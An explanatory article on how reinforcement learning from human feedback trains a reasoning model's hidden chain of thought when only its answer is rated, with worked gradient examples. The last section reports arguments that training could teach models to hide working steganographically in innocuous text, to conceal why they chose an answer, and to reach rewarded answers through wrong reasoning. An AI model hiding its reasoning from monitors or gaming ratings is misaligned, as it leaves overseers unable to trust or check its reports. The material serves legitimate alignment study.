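# Keeping a language model's own reasoning in the prompt but out of the ratings in RLHF

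## What does it mean to keep reasoning in the prompt but out of the rating?

A language model is a program that continues text. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer a request, and that reasoning stays in the prompt while the model writes the answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains such a model further, making it more likely to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's preferences, score highly. A developer who trains a reasoning model this way has to decide what to show the scorers, and one option is to show them only the answer.

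Hidden reasoning is the text that the developer cuts out before the answer is rated. Researchers also call it inner monologue, scratchpad, thought or chain of thought. The rater is the person or program that scores the answer, and an answer-only rating is a score that depends only on the request and the answer. The rater judges the answer without the reasoning that led to it, which looks odd at first.

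### Why a model writes before it answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model reads all the text so far, called its prompt or context, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Each token the model writes becomes part of the prompt for every later step, just like the words the user typed. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer is therefore already "in the prompt" when the answer begins.

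A language model does the same amount of computation for each token. *Thinking LLMs* (2024), a paper from Meta and two American universities, concludes that a model that answers immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation for the first token of its answer, however hard the question. Reasoning first allows more computation and gives the model somewhere to keep intermediate results. *NN Inner Monologue*, a web essay on the technique, speculates that models such as GPT-3 have no internal state to carry a calculation forward and so reuse their own output as working memory. The essay dates the discovery to July 2020, when early users of GPT-3 noticed that it failed at most simple multiplication but could get the right result if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked the problem out step by step.

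The same essay uses a toy model to explain why small steps help. Suppose each of n steps succeeds with probability P, and one error makes everything after it wrong. The whole calculation then succeeds with probability Pⁿ. Over five steps, a 90% success rate per step gives 59% overall, while 99% gives 95%. Writing the steps down raises P by replacing one hard step with several easier ones, and the gain compounds over the calculation.

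Longer reasoning goes with better answers in models that have learned to use it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with downloadable weights and three settings for reasoning effort. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger model scored 50.4% at the low setting, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, all without tools. But the reasoning has to be trained too. *Thinking LLMs* started from a model tuned to answer directly, and prompting it to think first typically gave worse answers than letting it reply straight away.

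### The RLHF loop and the reward model

RLHF repeats a cycle. The model writes several outputs for the same request, a rater gives each output a number, and a training rule adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Then the adjusted model writes the next batch. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who want to adapt a reasoning model to their own task, summarizes the cycle as "sample, grade, update". The update in that guide is a policy gradient, which changes the probability of each sampled text in proportion to how far its score lies above or below a baseline. The cycle gives the model no correct text to copy, unlike instruction tuning, a usually earlier stage of supervised training in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to instructions.

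People can rate outputs directly, but training soon produces too many for them to rate. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that one of the company's reasoning models, R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question, which comes to more than five million outputs. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek used an oracle, a rater that the developer assumes is always right, such as a program that compares an answer with the known solution. Where no such check exists, developers use a judge model (a language model instructed to grade outputs) or a reward model, which learns to predict preferences.

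A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which an annotator has picked the better one, so annotators don't have to score answers on an absolute scale. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, where a user asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the first, and the pair goes into the training data with that label.

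To turn such choices into scores, the usual method borrows a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assigns each item a strength p greater than zero and assumes that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, shows, one can write each strength as p = eʳ, where r may be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom of the fraction by e to the power r₁ then gives, for a request x and two answers y₁ and y₂:

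**P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)**

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so only the difference between them matters.

In practice r is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole text. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the answer the annotator chose and y_r is the one they rejected. The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, which leads to a larger correction. After training, the reward model scores single answers, and it can do so millions of times. Lambert treats the formula as a useful approximation of human preferences. It is only an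 approximation because annotators contradict each other and themselves, and a single number per answer cannot express every pattern in their choices.

A reward model learns to judge text in the format of its training pairs. *Thinking LLMs* gives this as one reason for leaving reasoning out of the rating: the available judges had learned to assess responses, none could assess a model's private thoughts, and collecting human thoughts to train one would be hard. Even with such data, it was unclear whether thoughts that help people would also help a language model. The paper's other reason is that the user receives only the response, so the response is what should be optimised.

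### Notation

The request is x, and the policy π is the model treated as a rule for choosing text. The model first draws its hidden reasoning z from π(z|x), the distribution over all the reasoning it might write given the request (the bar means "given"). It then draws the answer y from π(y|x, z), so the answer's probabilities depend on both the request and the reasoning actually written. The probability of the complete output is the product π(z|x) · π(y|x, z). The rating R(x, y) is a function of the request and the answer only, so z is not one of its inputs.

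*Thinking LLMs* uses the same letters, z for the thoughts and y for the response. The prompt instructs the model to put its thoughts after one fixed phrase and its response after another, so that a simple text search can find the boundary. The model writes eight outputs for each request. A judge scores the responses without their thoughts, and the software selects the best and the worst. The software then puts the thoughts back, so the training pair consists of two complete outputs, each with z followed by y.

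### Four separate choices

People often speak of reasoning as "hidden" or "not trained on" as if each phrase described a single switch. There are four:

1. Does the model read z while it writes y?
2. Does the rater read z?
3. Does the training loss, the quantity that training pushes down, cover the tokens of z?
4. Does the user see z?

A reasoning model normally reads its own reasoning before it answers, but a developer can make it skip the reasoning. In *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a gpt-oss model to predict people's survey-style choices. They inserted the header that announces the final answer, so the model answered immediately and there was no z for the answer to depend on. They trained only on the answer token. They preferred to skip the reasoning because the model might reach correct predictions through ungrounded ideas about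 the people.

The rater sees only what the developer includes in the rater's input. When DeepSeek trained R1, it rated helpfulness on the final summary alone and safety on the reasoning and summary together.

Which tokens count toward the loss is a separate question from which tokens the model conditions on, though readers easily confuse the two. A loss mask leaves chosen tokens out of the training loss, but the model still reads them. In *EKLAV*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained small models to rank search results using reasoning from a larger teacher model. The training text included the teacher's reasoning, but the loss covered only the final answer. Because the answer tokens still depend on the masked reasoning before them, the mask does not remove its influence. A mask can also protect a model's habit of reasoning. The experiments in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) used example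 answers without reasoning, formatted with an empty reasoning block. Masking that block kept the training from rewarding the model for leaving its reasoning empty.

A similar mask exists in reinforcement learning. The post *Paper: Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* describes "reward targeting", which removes from the update the term that would reinforce reasoning for leading to safe-looking answers. The rater reads only the answer, and its score trains only the answer, whereas in ordinary answer-only rating the score also trains the reasoning.

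Whether the user sees z is a product decision. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises developers to show end users a filtered summary instead of the raw reasoning, which may contain harmful content or reveal confidential instructions. Developers can read all of the raw reasoning from gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's current guide to its commercial models, those models' reasoning tokens are not visible to developers through the programming interface, although they take up room in the model's context and are billed.

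The table sets out the useful combinations. The first row is the method in its usual form.

| Set-up | Model reads z while answering | Rater reads z | Loss covers z | User sees z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only rating, as in *Thinking LLMs* | yes | no | yes | no |
| The same model in an app with a "show thoughts" button | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A safety judge reads the whole output; the app shows only the answer | yes | yes | yes | no |
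| A maths tutor whose working is part of its reply, rated as a whole | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward targeting, for the reward in question | yes | no | no | either |
| A teacher's reasoning as context only, as in *EKLAV* | yes | no rater | no | no |
| A model sent straight to its answer | no z exists | – | – | – |

The word "hidden" can therefore be misleading, because raters may have seen reasoning that is hidden from users, while reasoning that users can see in a chat window may never have counted towards a score.

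### One request from start to finish

To separate reasoning from the answer, software must detect where one ends and the other begins. OpenAI (2025) released a format that marks this, Harmony, with its gpt-oss models. Every message the model writes belongs to a channel. The analysis channel holds the chain of thought, the final channel holds what the user should see, and the commentary channel is mainly for calls to outside tools. Special tokens mark the boundaries. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) points out that the reasoning is otherwise ordinary text, which a parser sends into a separate stream when the model produces the token for the analysis channel.

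OpenAI's documentation uses the request "What is 2 + 2?". Leaving aside a system message with settings such as the date and the reasoning effort, the prompt begins with a marker that opens a message, the word "user", a marker that opens the content, and the question. A closing marker follows, then another opening marker and the word "assistant". From here the model writes. It first names the analysis channel and produces its reasoning, in this case a restatement of the question and two remarks of two words each. It closes that message, opens a new one and names the final channel. At this moment, just before the first token of the answer, the model's prompt contains the following text, here without markers, role names and channel names:

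> What is 2 + 2? User asks: "What is 2 + 2?" Simple arithmetic. Provide answer.

The model now writes "2 + 2 = 4." and a marker that ends the output. In the notation above, x is the question, z is everything from "User asks" to "Provide answer", and y is the equation.

For the rating, the training software keeps the final channel and drops the analysis. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for the raters in its fine-tuning service, contains a template for a judge model with two blanks, one for a reference answer and one for the model's output. OpenAI offered that service for o4-mini, an older reasoning model, and is now winding it down, but the template suits any model's answer. With the blanks filled in for this request, the judge reads:

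> Reference: 2 + 2 = 4. Model answer: 2 + 2 = 4.

A separate instruction tells the judge to return 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a similar meaning and 0 otherwise. The question does not appear, because the reference answer stands in for it; a reward model trained on preferences would normally get both x and y. A developer could also replace the judge with a plain string comparison, but its reliability would depend on the matching rule. The strictest comparison in OpenAI's list would return 0 here, because the model's answer ends with a full stop and the reference does not. A looser one, which checks whether the answer contains the reference, would return 1.

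Once the score comes back, the training software attaches it to the complete output, reasoning included, and the update follows.

This separation depends on the parser correctly splitting the reasoning from the answer. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a case where it did not. The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b with reasoning switched off, and their scorer looked for an analysis channel only when they had asked for reasoning. The model wrote one anyway in all 1,000 outputs, so the scorer graded the reasoning and answer together, and 95 answers to logic problems counted as unreadable. The bug made some of the evaluation's results wrong. In a training loop, it would show the rater the reasoning that the developer meant to hide.

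Systems also differ in how long the reasoning stays in the prompt after the answer. Harmony drops it once the model has given a final answer, so if the user then asks "What about 9 / 2?", the model reads the first question and "2 + 2 = 4." but not its earlier analysis. Tool calls are an exception, because the model may still be reasoning when the tool's result arrives. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, by contrast, keep available reasoning from earlier turns by default. In either case, z is in the prompt throughout the answer that follows it.

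### Same answer, same rating

The defining property of answer-only rating is that two outputs with the same answer and different reasoning must get the same rating. Let R(x, z, y) stand for any rating, including one that might depend on the reasoning. The property requires, for every request x, every answer y and any two pieces of reasoning z and z′:

**R(x, z, y) = R(x, z′, y)**

Suppose the reasoning in one output treats the sum as simple arithmetic, while the reasoning in another first gives 5, expresses doubt, and settles on 4 because the user probably expects an even number. If both outputs end with "2 + 2 = 4.", they get the same score. People and judge models may score identical text differently on different occasions, so for them the equation means that each possible score has the same probability for both outputs.

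Reasoning can still affect the rating, but only by changing the answer. Good reasoning makes a correct y more likely. OpenAI warns that a model may also use up its token limit on reasoning before it produces any visible text. The rater then scores an empty answer.

This property is quick to check in real rewards. DeepSeek's helpfulness rating for R1 has it, since the rating is based only on the summary. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward does not, because it measures the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the target is English, an output that reasons entirely in English would score 1 and one that reasons half in Chinese would score 0.5, even if their answers were identical. The format reward also lacks the property, although it checks only that z sits between the proper tags, not what z says. When a developer adds several rewards together, one such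 term is normally enough to break the property for the total. *Thinking LLMs* subtracts points for long responses, which keeps the property as long as only the length of y is counted. A penalty on the length of the whole output would be a crude rating of the reasoning.

Two outputs with the same answer and the same rating can still change the model's weights by different amounts. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, and in DeepSeek's formula this penalty covers both the reasoning and the answer. The updates can therefore differ when the earlier model was less likely to produce one output's reasoning than the other's.

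## How does a rating of the answer train reasoning that nobody rated?

The rater returns one number, and the training software applies it to everything the model wrote, including the reasoning that the rater never saw. The software can do this without a separate rating of the reasoning because it needs only the rater's number and the probability the model gave to each token, which the model computes itself.

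### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the expected rating J, which is the average of R(x, y) over everything the model might write for the request x. A complete output has probability π(z|x) · π(y|x, z), so

**J = Σ_z Σ_y π(z|x) · π(y|x, z) · R(x, y)**

The gradient ∇J lists how much J changes for a small change in each of the model's weights. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, because the rating of a given answer is a fixed number. For any probability p, the chain rule gives ∇p = p · ∇log p, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Together these turn the double sum into an average over outputs that the model samples, written E:

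**∇J = E[R(x, y) · (∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y|x, z))]**

In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the gradient in this form, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Developers usually subtract a baseline b from the rating, often the average rating of the other outputs for the same request. This leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible outputs always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log p is Σ∇p = ∇1 = 0, and any constant times zero is still zero. The baseline does make single updates less erratic. The full rule is then:

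**∇J = E[(R(x, y) − b) · (∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y|x, z))]**

Inside the inner brackets, the reasoning term, ∇log π(z|x), is the change in the weights that makes the sampled reasoning more likely. The answer term, ∇log π(y|x, z), makes the sampled answer more likely after that reasoning. R − b multiplies both terms, so the reasoning and the answer become more or less likely together. Hiding z from the rater removes z from R but leaves the reasoning term in place, because that term comes from the probability of the output, which still includes z.

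Each term is a sum over tokens, so every token of the reasoning gets the same multiplier, whether it is part of the decisive step or filler. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 guide to the field, calls this the main problem of training reasoning models: "one final reward supervises many tokens".

Let V(z) be the average rating of the answers that the model gives after writing the reasoning z. Averaging over the answers turns the reasoning term into E[(V(z) − b) · ∇log π(z|x)]. The implied rating of the reasoning is therefore the average rating of the answers it leads to. Ordinary training doesn't compute V(z), but uses the rating of each sampled answer as a rough estimate of it.

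### A worked example

A model answering a maths question might write one of two kinds of reasoning, "work it out" or "guess", each half of the time. Working it out leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, and guessing does so 30% of the time. An oracle rates correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. The mean rating, 0.6, is used as the baseline.

Suppose the model chooses between the two kinds using two logits, raw scores that it converts into probabilities. When the two are equally likely, a small increase in the "work it out" logit raises the log-probability of working by half that increase and lowers the log-probability of guessing by the same amount. The table shows how much each possible output pushes this logit up or down.

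| Reasoning | Answer | Probability | R − b | Push on the logit | Probability × push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| work it out | right | 0.45 | +0.4 | +0.20 | +0.090 |
| work it out | wrong | 0.05 | −0.6 | −0.30 | −0.015 |
| guess | right | 0.15 | +0.4 | −0.20 | −0.030 |
| guess | wrong | 0.35 | −0.6 | +0.30 | +0.105 |

The last column adds up to 0.15. You can also get this figure by multiplying the probability of working by how far its expected rating exceeds the mean: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15. The "guess" logit gets a push of −0.15. After one update with a step size of 1, the model works the problem out 57% of the time, and the expected rating rises from 0.60 to about 0.64 even if the answers after each kind of reasoning are no better than before. The oracle compared only the final answers with the known solution.

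One output in five is a lucky guess or a failed calculation, and its rating trains the model toward guessing instead of calculating. Training relies on the other outputs to outweigh these.

The answer term also contributes to the same update. If right and wrong answers have their own pair of logits after each kind of reasoning, the push towards the right answer is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 after working and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105 after guessing. The guesses have more room to improve, so the update improves them more. If they were also right 90% of the time, the push on the reasoning would fall to zero, because V(z) would be the same for both kinds.

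### How much of the rating is chance

A rating that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The choice of reasoning contributes 0.3² = 0.09 of this, because each kind of reasoning has an average rating 0.3 away from the mean. The rest comes from chance in the answer once the reasoning is fixed, which has a variance of 0.09 after working and 0.21 after guessing, or 0.15 on average. So five eighths of the variance in the ratings carries no information about which kind of reasoning was better.

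The software can reduce the chance part by holding a piece of reasoning fixed, sampling M answers after it and averaging their ratings. This divides the 0.15 by M, giving 0.0375 with four answers, and leaves the 0.09 unchanged. If the software compares one worked solution with one guess, using a single answer for each, the worked solution scores higher 63% of the time, and most of the remaining cases are ties. With four answers each, it scores higher 95% of the time.

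Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, tested this on GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each output relative to a group of outputs for the same request. They trained a small vision-language model on mathematics and then measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

| Pieces of reasoning per question | Answers per piece | Seconds per training step | Correct on GSM8K |
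|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 111 | 62.5% |
| 16 | 1 | 225 | 65.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 133 | 70.6% |

The last two rows have the same number of rated answers. Extra answers take less time because they reuse reasoning the model has already written.

Their analysis also explains why sampling more pieces of reasoning can't fully replace sampling more answers for each one. More pieces give a better estimate of the group average, but each piece's score still rests on one answer, so the error in that score levels off above zero. With M answers per piece, the leading part of that error shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The update still becomes steadier as the number of pieces grows, because it averages over all of them.

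Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Credit*, measured the two parts of the variance directly. Their model reasons in blends of token representations instead of readable text, but it too is rated only on its answer. For each of 256 GSM8K questions, they sampled four thoughts and 40 answers per thought. Before training, the variance between thoughts was 0.0244 and the variance among answers to the same thought was 0.0376, a ratio close to the one in the example above. When they trained with two thoughts per question, sampling four answers per thought instead of one raised accuracy from 82.3% to 84.5%, and sampling eight added almost nothing more.

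When exactly one answer is correct, the software can remove the randomness that comes from sampling an answer. In the method of Zhou and colleagues, the model writes only the reasoning. The software then appends the correct answer and computes the probability the model assigns to it. This probability is V(z), so it can rate the reasoning without a sampled answer. The average gradient is the same as before, but less noisy. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. One trained by checking sampled answers scored 47.0%, and the starting model scored 33.3%. The equivalence fails when an answer can take several correct forms, such as 8/5 and 1.6, but the method still worked in practice with one of them as the reference.

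### What changes when the reasoning is masked

A loss mask on z deletes the reasoning term from the update. What remains is

**E[(R(x, y) − b) · ∇log π(y|x, z)]**

In the example, the push of 0.15 disappears. The model still guesses half the time and learns only to give better answers after each kind of reasoning. This update is no longer the gradient of the expected rating, because it leaves out the gain from choosing better reasoning.

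A real model's reasoning can still change, because a language model uses the same weights for every token, whereas the example gave every decision its own logits. An update that makes a good answer more likely after z also shifts the probabilities of the tokens in z, in a direction that the rating does not control. *EKLAV* describes a related effect in supervised training, where the loss on the answer still adjusts the weights that process the masked reasoning because the answer tokens depend on the model's internal representation of it.

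Some developers mask the reasoning on purpose. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma model to argue moral dilemmas, using the model itself to judge which argument was better. They masked the thinking tokens because rewards aimed at the output can still put pressure on the chain of thought. After training, the model reversed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases when the two options were swapped, down from 14.3%. A comparison run without the mask showed a similar gain in consistency, but it sided more often with whoever was telling the story, and its language shifted less towards firm prescriptions. That run also applied the length penalty to the thinking, so the mask alone may not account for the differences. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn much of what a rating teaches about answers while its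 reasoning is masked.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the reverse mask, which trains only the reasoning. Its method doesn't use known solutions. Instead, it rewards each output according to how many of the model's other outputs reached the same answer. If the answer tokens are also trained, the model can earn this reward by making one answer ever more likely regardless of the question, and in earlier methods of this type, models came to give the same final answer to whole batches of different problems. With the answer tokens masked, the reward could train only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer, and training stayed stable. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for ordinary majority voting and 43.9% for training with the true solutions.

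A fixed mask differs from leaving out tokens at random to save computation. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) trains on a random selection of each output's tokens and divides each selected token's contribution by its chance of selection. A token with a 50% chance of selection counts double when selected, so the average gradient is the same as with all tokens. This correction requires every token to have some chance of selection. Reasoning tokens under a fixed mask have none, so reweighting cannot restore their contribution to the gradient.

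### The penalty for drifting

The usual RLHF penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, the reference model π₀, comes off the rating. It is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of an output. Because the output's probability is a product, this logarithm splits in the same way as the gradient did:

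**log [π(z, y|x) / π₀(z, y|x)] = log [π(z|x) / π₀(z|x)] + log [π(y|x, z) / π₀(y|x, z)]**

The rating depends only on the answer, while the penalty applies to both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning often accounts for more of the penalty. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the penalty adds up over tokens, so a reasoning segment of 100 to 500 tokens can incur about a hundred times the penalty of a one-token decision. If the drift per token were equal, 400 tokens of reasoning before a 40-token answer would incur ten times the answer's penalty.

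The penalty also changes what training aims at. The policy with the best balance of rating and penalty has a known form:

**π\*(z, y|x) = π₀(z, y|x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)**

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5 in the example, every output with a right answer gets a weight of e² ≈ 7.4, and every output with a wrong answer gets a weight of 1. The best policy then works the problem out 70% of the time, up from 50%, and is right 92% of the time, up from 60%. But 75% of its right answers still come from working the problem out, the same share as in the reference model, because the weight depends only on the answer and a lucky guess gets as much as a sound calculation. In this ideal solution, training makes good answers more common but doesn't change the mix of reasoning behind each answer.

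Developers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty when training reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues left it out, citing evidence that removing it makes little difference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that several other groups argue for removing it because models naturally move away from the reference model as they learn long reasoning. It keeps the penalty, however, for stability and to preserve variety in the outputs, and periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. The penalty can also cover reasoning that the policy gradient doesn't. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues masked the thinking tokens in the policy gradient but applied the KL penalty to the whole output, so the only direct effect of training on the model's thinking was to pull it back towards its starting point.

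### Training on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the sampling loop of policy gradients and trains on pairs of outputs in which a rater has preferred one to the other. It follows from the formula for the best policy. Solving that formula for the rating gives R = β · log(π\*/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the request. In the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two ratings matters, so the constant cancels. For a model that answers directly, with y⁺ as the preferred answer and y⁻ as the rejected one, the loss is

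**−log σ( β · log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )**

A reasoning model complicates this because the rater compared only the answers, so the formula uses π(y|x), the probability of reaching answer y by any route z: π(y|x) = Σ_z π(z|x) · π(y|x, z). In the example, the sum has two parts, 0.45 for working out the right answer and 0.15 for guessing it. A real model has too many routes to add up, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of just 100 tokens.

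Developers therefore use the one piece of reasoning that the model wrote, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*. They replace π(y|x) with π(z, y|x), the probability of that reasoning and the answer together. *Thinking LLMs* trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs that include the reasoning, so its loss covers reasoning that its judge never received. The gradient of that loss contains the same reasoning and answer terms as the policy gradient, added for the preferred output and subtracted for the rejected one.

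Of the example's pairs of one right and one wrong answer, 66% have a right answer that was worked out and a wrong one that was guessed, so the loss favours working the answer out. In another 31%, both answers came from the same kind of reasoning. In the remaining 3%, the right answer was a lucky guess and the wrong one a failed calculation, so the loss favours guessing.

An identity shows what the substitution adds:

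**log π(z, y|x) = log π(y|x) + log π(z|x, y)**

The extra part, π(z|x, y), measures how typical this reasoning is among all the outputs that end in this answer. The rater expressed no preference about it, yet training can lower the loss by making the preferred output's reasoning more typical, without making the preferred answer more likely. With unlimited, varied pairs and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the policy π\* above minimises both the intended loss and the substitute, and it leaves π(z|x, y) as it was in the reference model. But a real data set contains only a handful of outputs per request, so incidental features of their reasoning affect the update along with the preference.

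Zhu and colleagues treat this as a problem of noise. Pieces of reasoning are long and vary widely, so their log-probabilities and the resulting gradient vary greatly from sample to sample. They mix the usual gradient with one from pairs that the model wrote with its reasoning switched off. The second gradient is steadier but biased, because it ignores reasoning. With equal weights, the mixture keeps only a quarter of the variance that comes from sampling the reasoning. The method beat the best competing method by up to 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) instead replaces the sum that can't be computed with a lower bound that can, then trains the model to raise that bound.

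### Vestigial reasoning

A phrase can persist in the reasoning even if it never improved the answer. Suppose that, after choosing whether to work a problem out or guess, the model adds "let me think about this carefully" to 80% of its worked solutions and 20% of its guesses, and that the phrase has no effect on the answer. If the model starts with equal numbers of worked solutions and guesses, half of all outputs contain the phrase. As training makes worked solutions more common, that share rises towards 80%. The phrase spreads because it accompanies reasoning that leads to good ratings. On average, training neither reinforces nor discourages the phrase itself, since worked solutions are right equally often with and without it. Researchers call such phrases vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

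Luck has a similar effect. If only one of eight sampled outputs contains some odd phrase, the update makes the phrase more likely if that output happens to be right and less likely if it is wrong. These changes balance over many updates, but training is finite, so the phrase's frequency can drift. The rating doesn't correct this drift. A KL penalty does, but it pulls the frequency towards the reference model's, which may not be zero.

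Reasoning that once helped can also stop helping. The answer term improves the answers that follow poor reasoning as well as those that follow good reasoning, and as the difference between them narrows, the training signal for the reasoning weakens. Zhao and colleagues found that the variance in ratings between thoughts had dropped from 0.0244 to 0.0043 by the end of training, while the random variation from the answers had grown. With one answer per thought, ranking two thoughts by their ratings was then barely better than chance. The thoughts had not necessarily become useless, since they may all have become similarly good.

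Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) at Stanford provide more direct evidence in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. To test whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at each successive token, forced an immediate answer and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. During training, this measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. It ended near zero on 18, so on those tasks the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason. The researchers suggest that such reasoning is either an explanation after the fact or one of the "incidental by-products" of training. On the tasks where this measure and a test of the reasoning's clarity both ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about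 as well or better.

The models were small, the tasks were mostly short puzzles, and the pattern did not hold everywhere. When a model's accuracy rose by more than 50 points, it reliably came to depend more on its reasoning. In a simulated robot task, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained without reasoning succeeded on 10.6% of familiar objects, while one that reasoned first succeeded on 31.4% with the same number of answers per question.

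*When Should Agents Think?* (2026) trains agents that act over many turns, and identifies the turns in successful runs where the reasoning was unnecessary. Masking the reasoning tokens in those turns stops the reward from reinforcing them, but it gives the model no reason to stop writing them, so the method adds a separate loss that teaches the model to end its reasoning at those turns. Penalizing the length of the whole output would also discourage useless tokens, but the rating would then no longer depend only on the answer.

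## What does the rating measure, and miss, when the reasoning is left out?

An early argument about RLHF also started from length. After watching people use ChatGPT, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that raters want answers to hard questions to be both short and correct, but that a model like GPT-3 could manage only one. It could get the answer right by writing out the steps, which made the output long, but when it replied at once, its short answers were often wrong. Because the steps were part of the output, raters who disliked long outputs were marking down the text that made the answers correct.

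The maths question from the previous section, which the model worked out or guessed equally often, shows how this can reverse the training. If the rater reads the reasoning and deducts 0.7 points for long working, the average score for working it out falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Guessing still scores 0.3, so the mean is 0.25. The push on the "work it out" logit is then 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.25) = −0.025, compared with +0.15 when the rater saw only the answer. Training now favours guessing, and if it runs long enough, accuracy falls towards 30%. Any deduction above 0.6 reverses the training in this way, because working the question out adds 0.6 to accuracy.

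Branwen expected models to do something subtler than guess. A model has spare computation at every token, and it could learn to use this to carry out part of a calculation while writing ordinary-looking words. Suppose it gives two answers to 42 × 42 similar probabilities, and by chance the word "a" in its opening phrase makes the lower answer slightly more likely, while "an" favours the higher one. If the model writes "a" and the lower answer is right, the update reinforces both the word and its link to the answer. Branwen thought many such accidents could build up into a private code, with perhaps 25 bits of working hidden in a polite preamble, enough to distinguish more than 33 million possibilities. Raters would reward this steganography (hiding a message in ordinary text) without noticing, because they see only a short, correct answer.

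One reader in the same thread replied that RLHF had made answers longer. When asked for the maximum number of points where a circle and a triangle can intersect, GPT-4 gave the correct answer, 6, and then explained it step by step. The reader suggested that a developer who wanted brevity could let a wordy model reason and have a second model condense the result into one sentence, which would remove the incentive to use a code. Branwen answered that the fair comparison was with an untuned model prompted to be equally accurate, and that raters still prefer the shorter of two correct outputs. Neither side measured how strong that preference was. The reader's proposal already shared the main feature of answer-only rating, since it let the model reason at length without being penalised for it.

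Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, hoped that models which can pass notes to their later selves only as text would put their important thoughts into readable words. But training sometimes rewards concealment, for example when a model would lose points by admitting that it chose an answer because it would score well. Kokotajlo also warned that developers would by default apply RLHF to the whole chain of thought, leaving the model no secret scratchpad for unrated reasoning. For reasoning models, the default has turned out at least partly different. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes reinforcement learning in which nobody supervises the reasoning directly and training changes it only through its contribution to a well-rated answer.

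### Right answers from wrong reasoning

When the reasoning is left out, an impatient rater can't penalize it, but the rater also can't see its mistakes. *ContextRL* (2026) gives a physics example with pictures of two pairs of magnets, one of which has two south poles facing each other. The model misread these as a north and a south pole, concluded that they attract, and still chose the correct option, B. A checker that looks only at the letter gives this answer full marks. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports the same difficulty in training a model on medical multiple-choice questions, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

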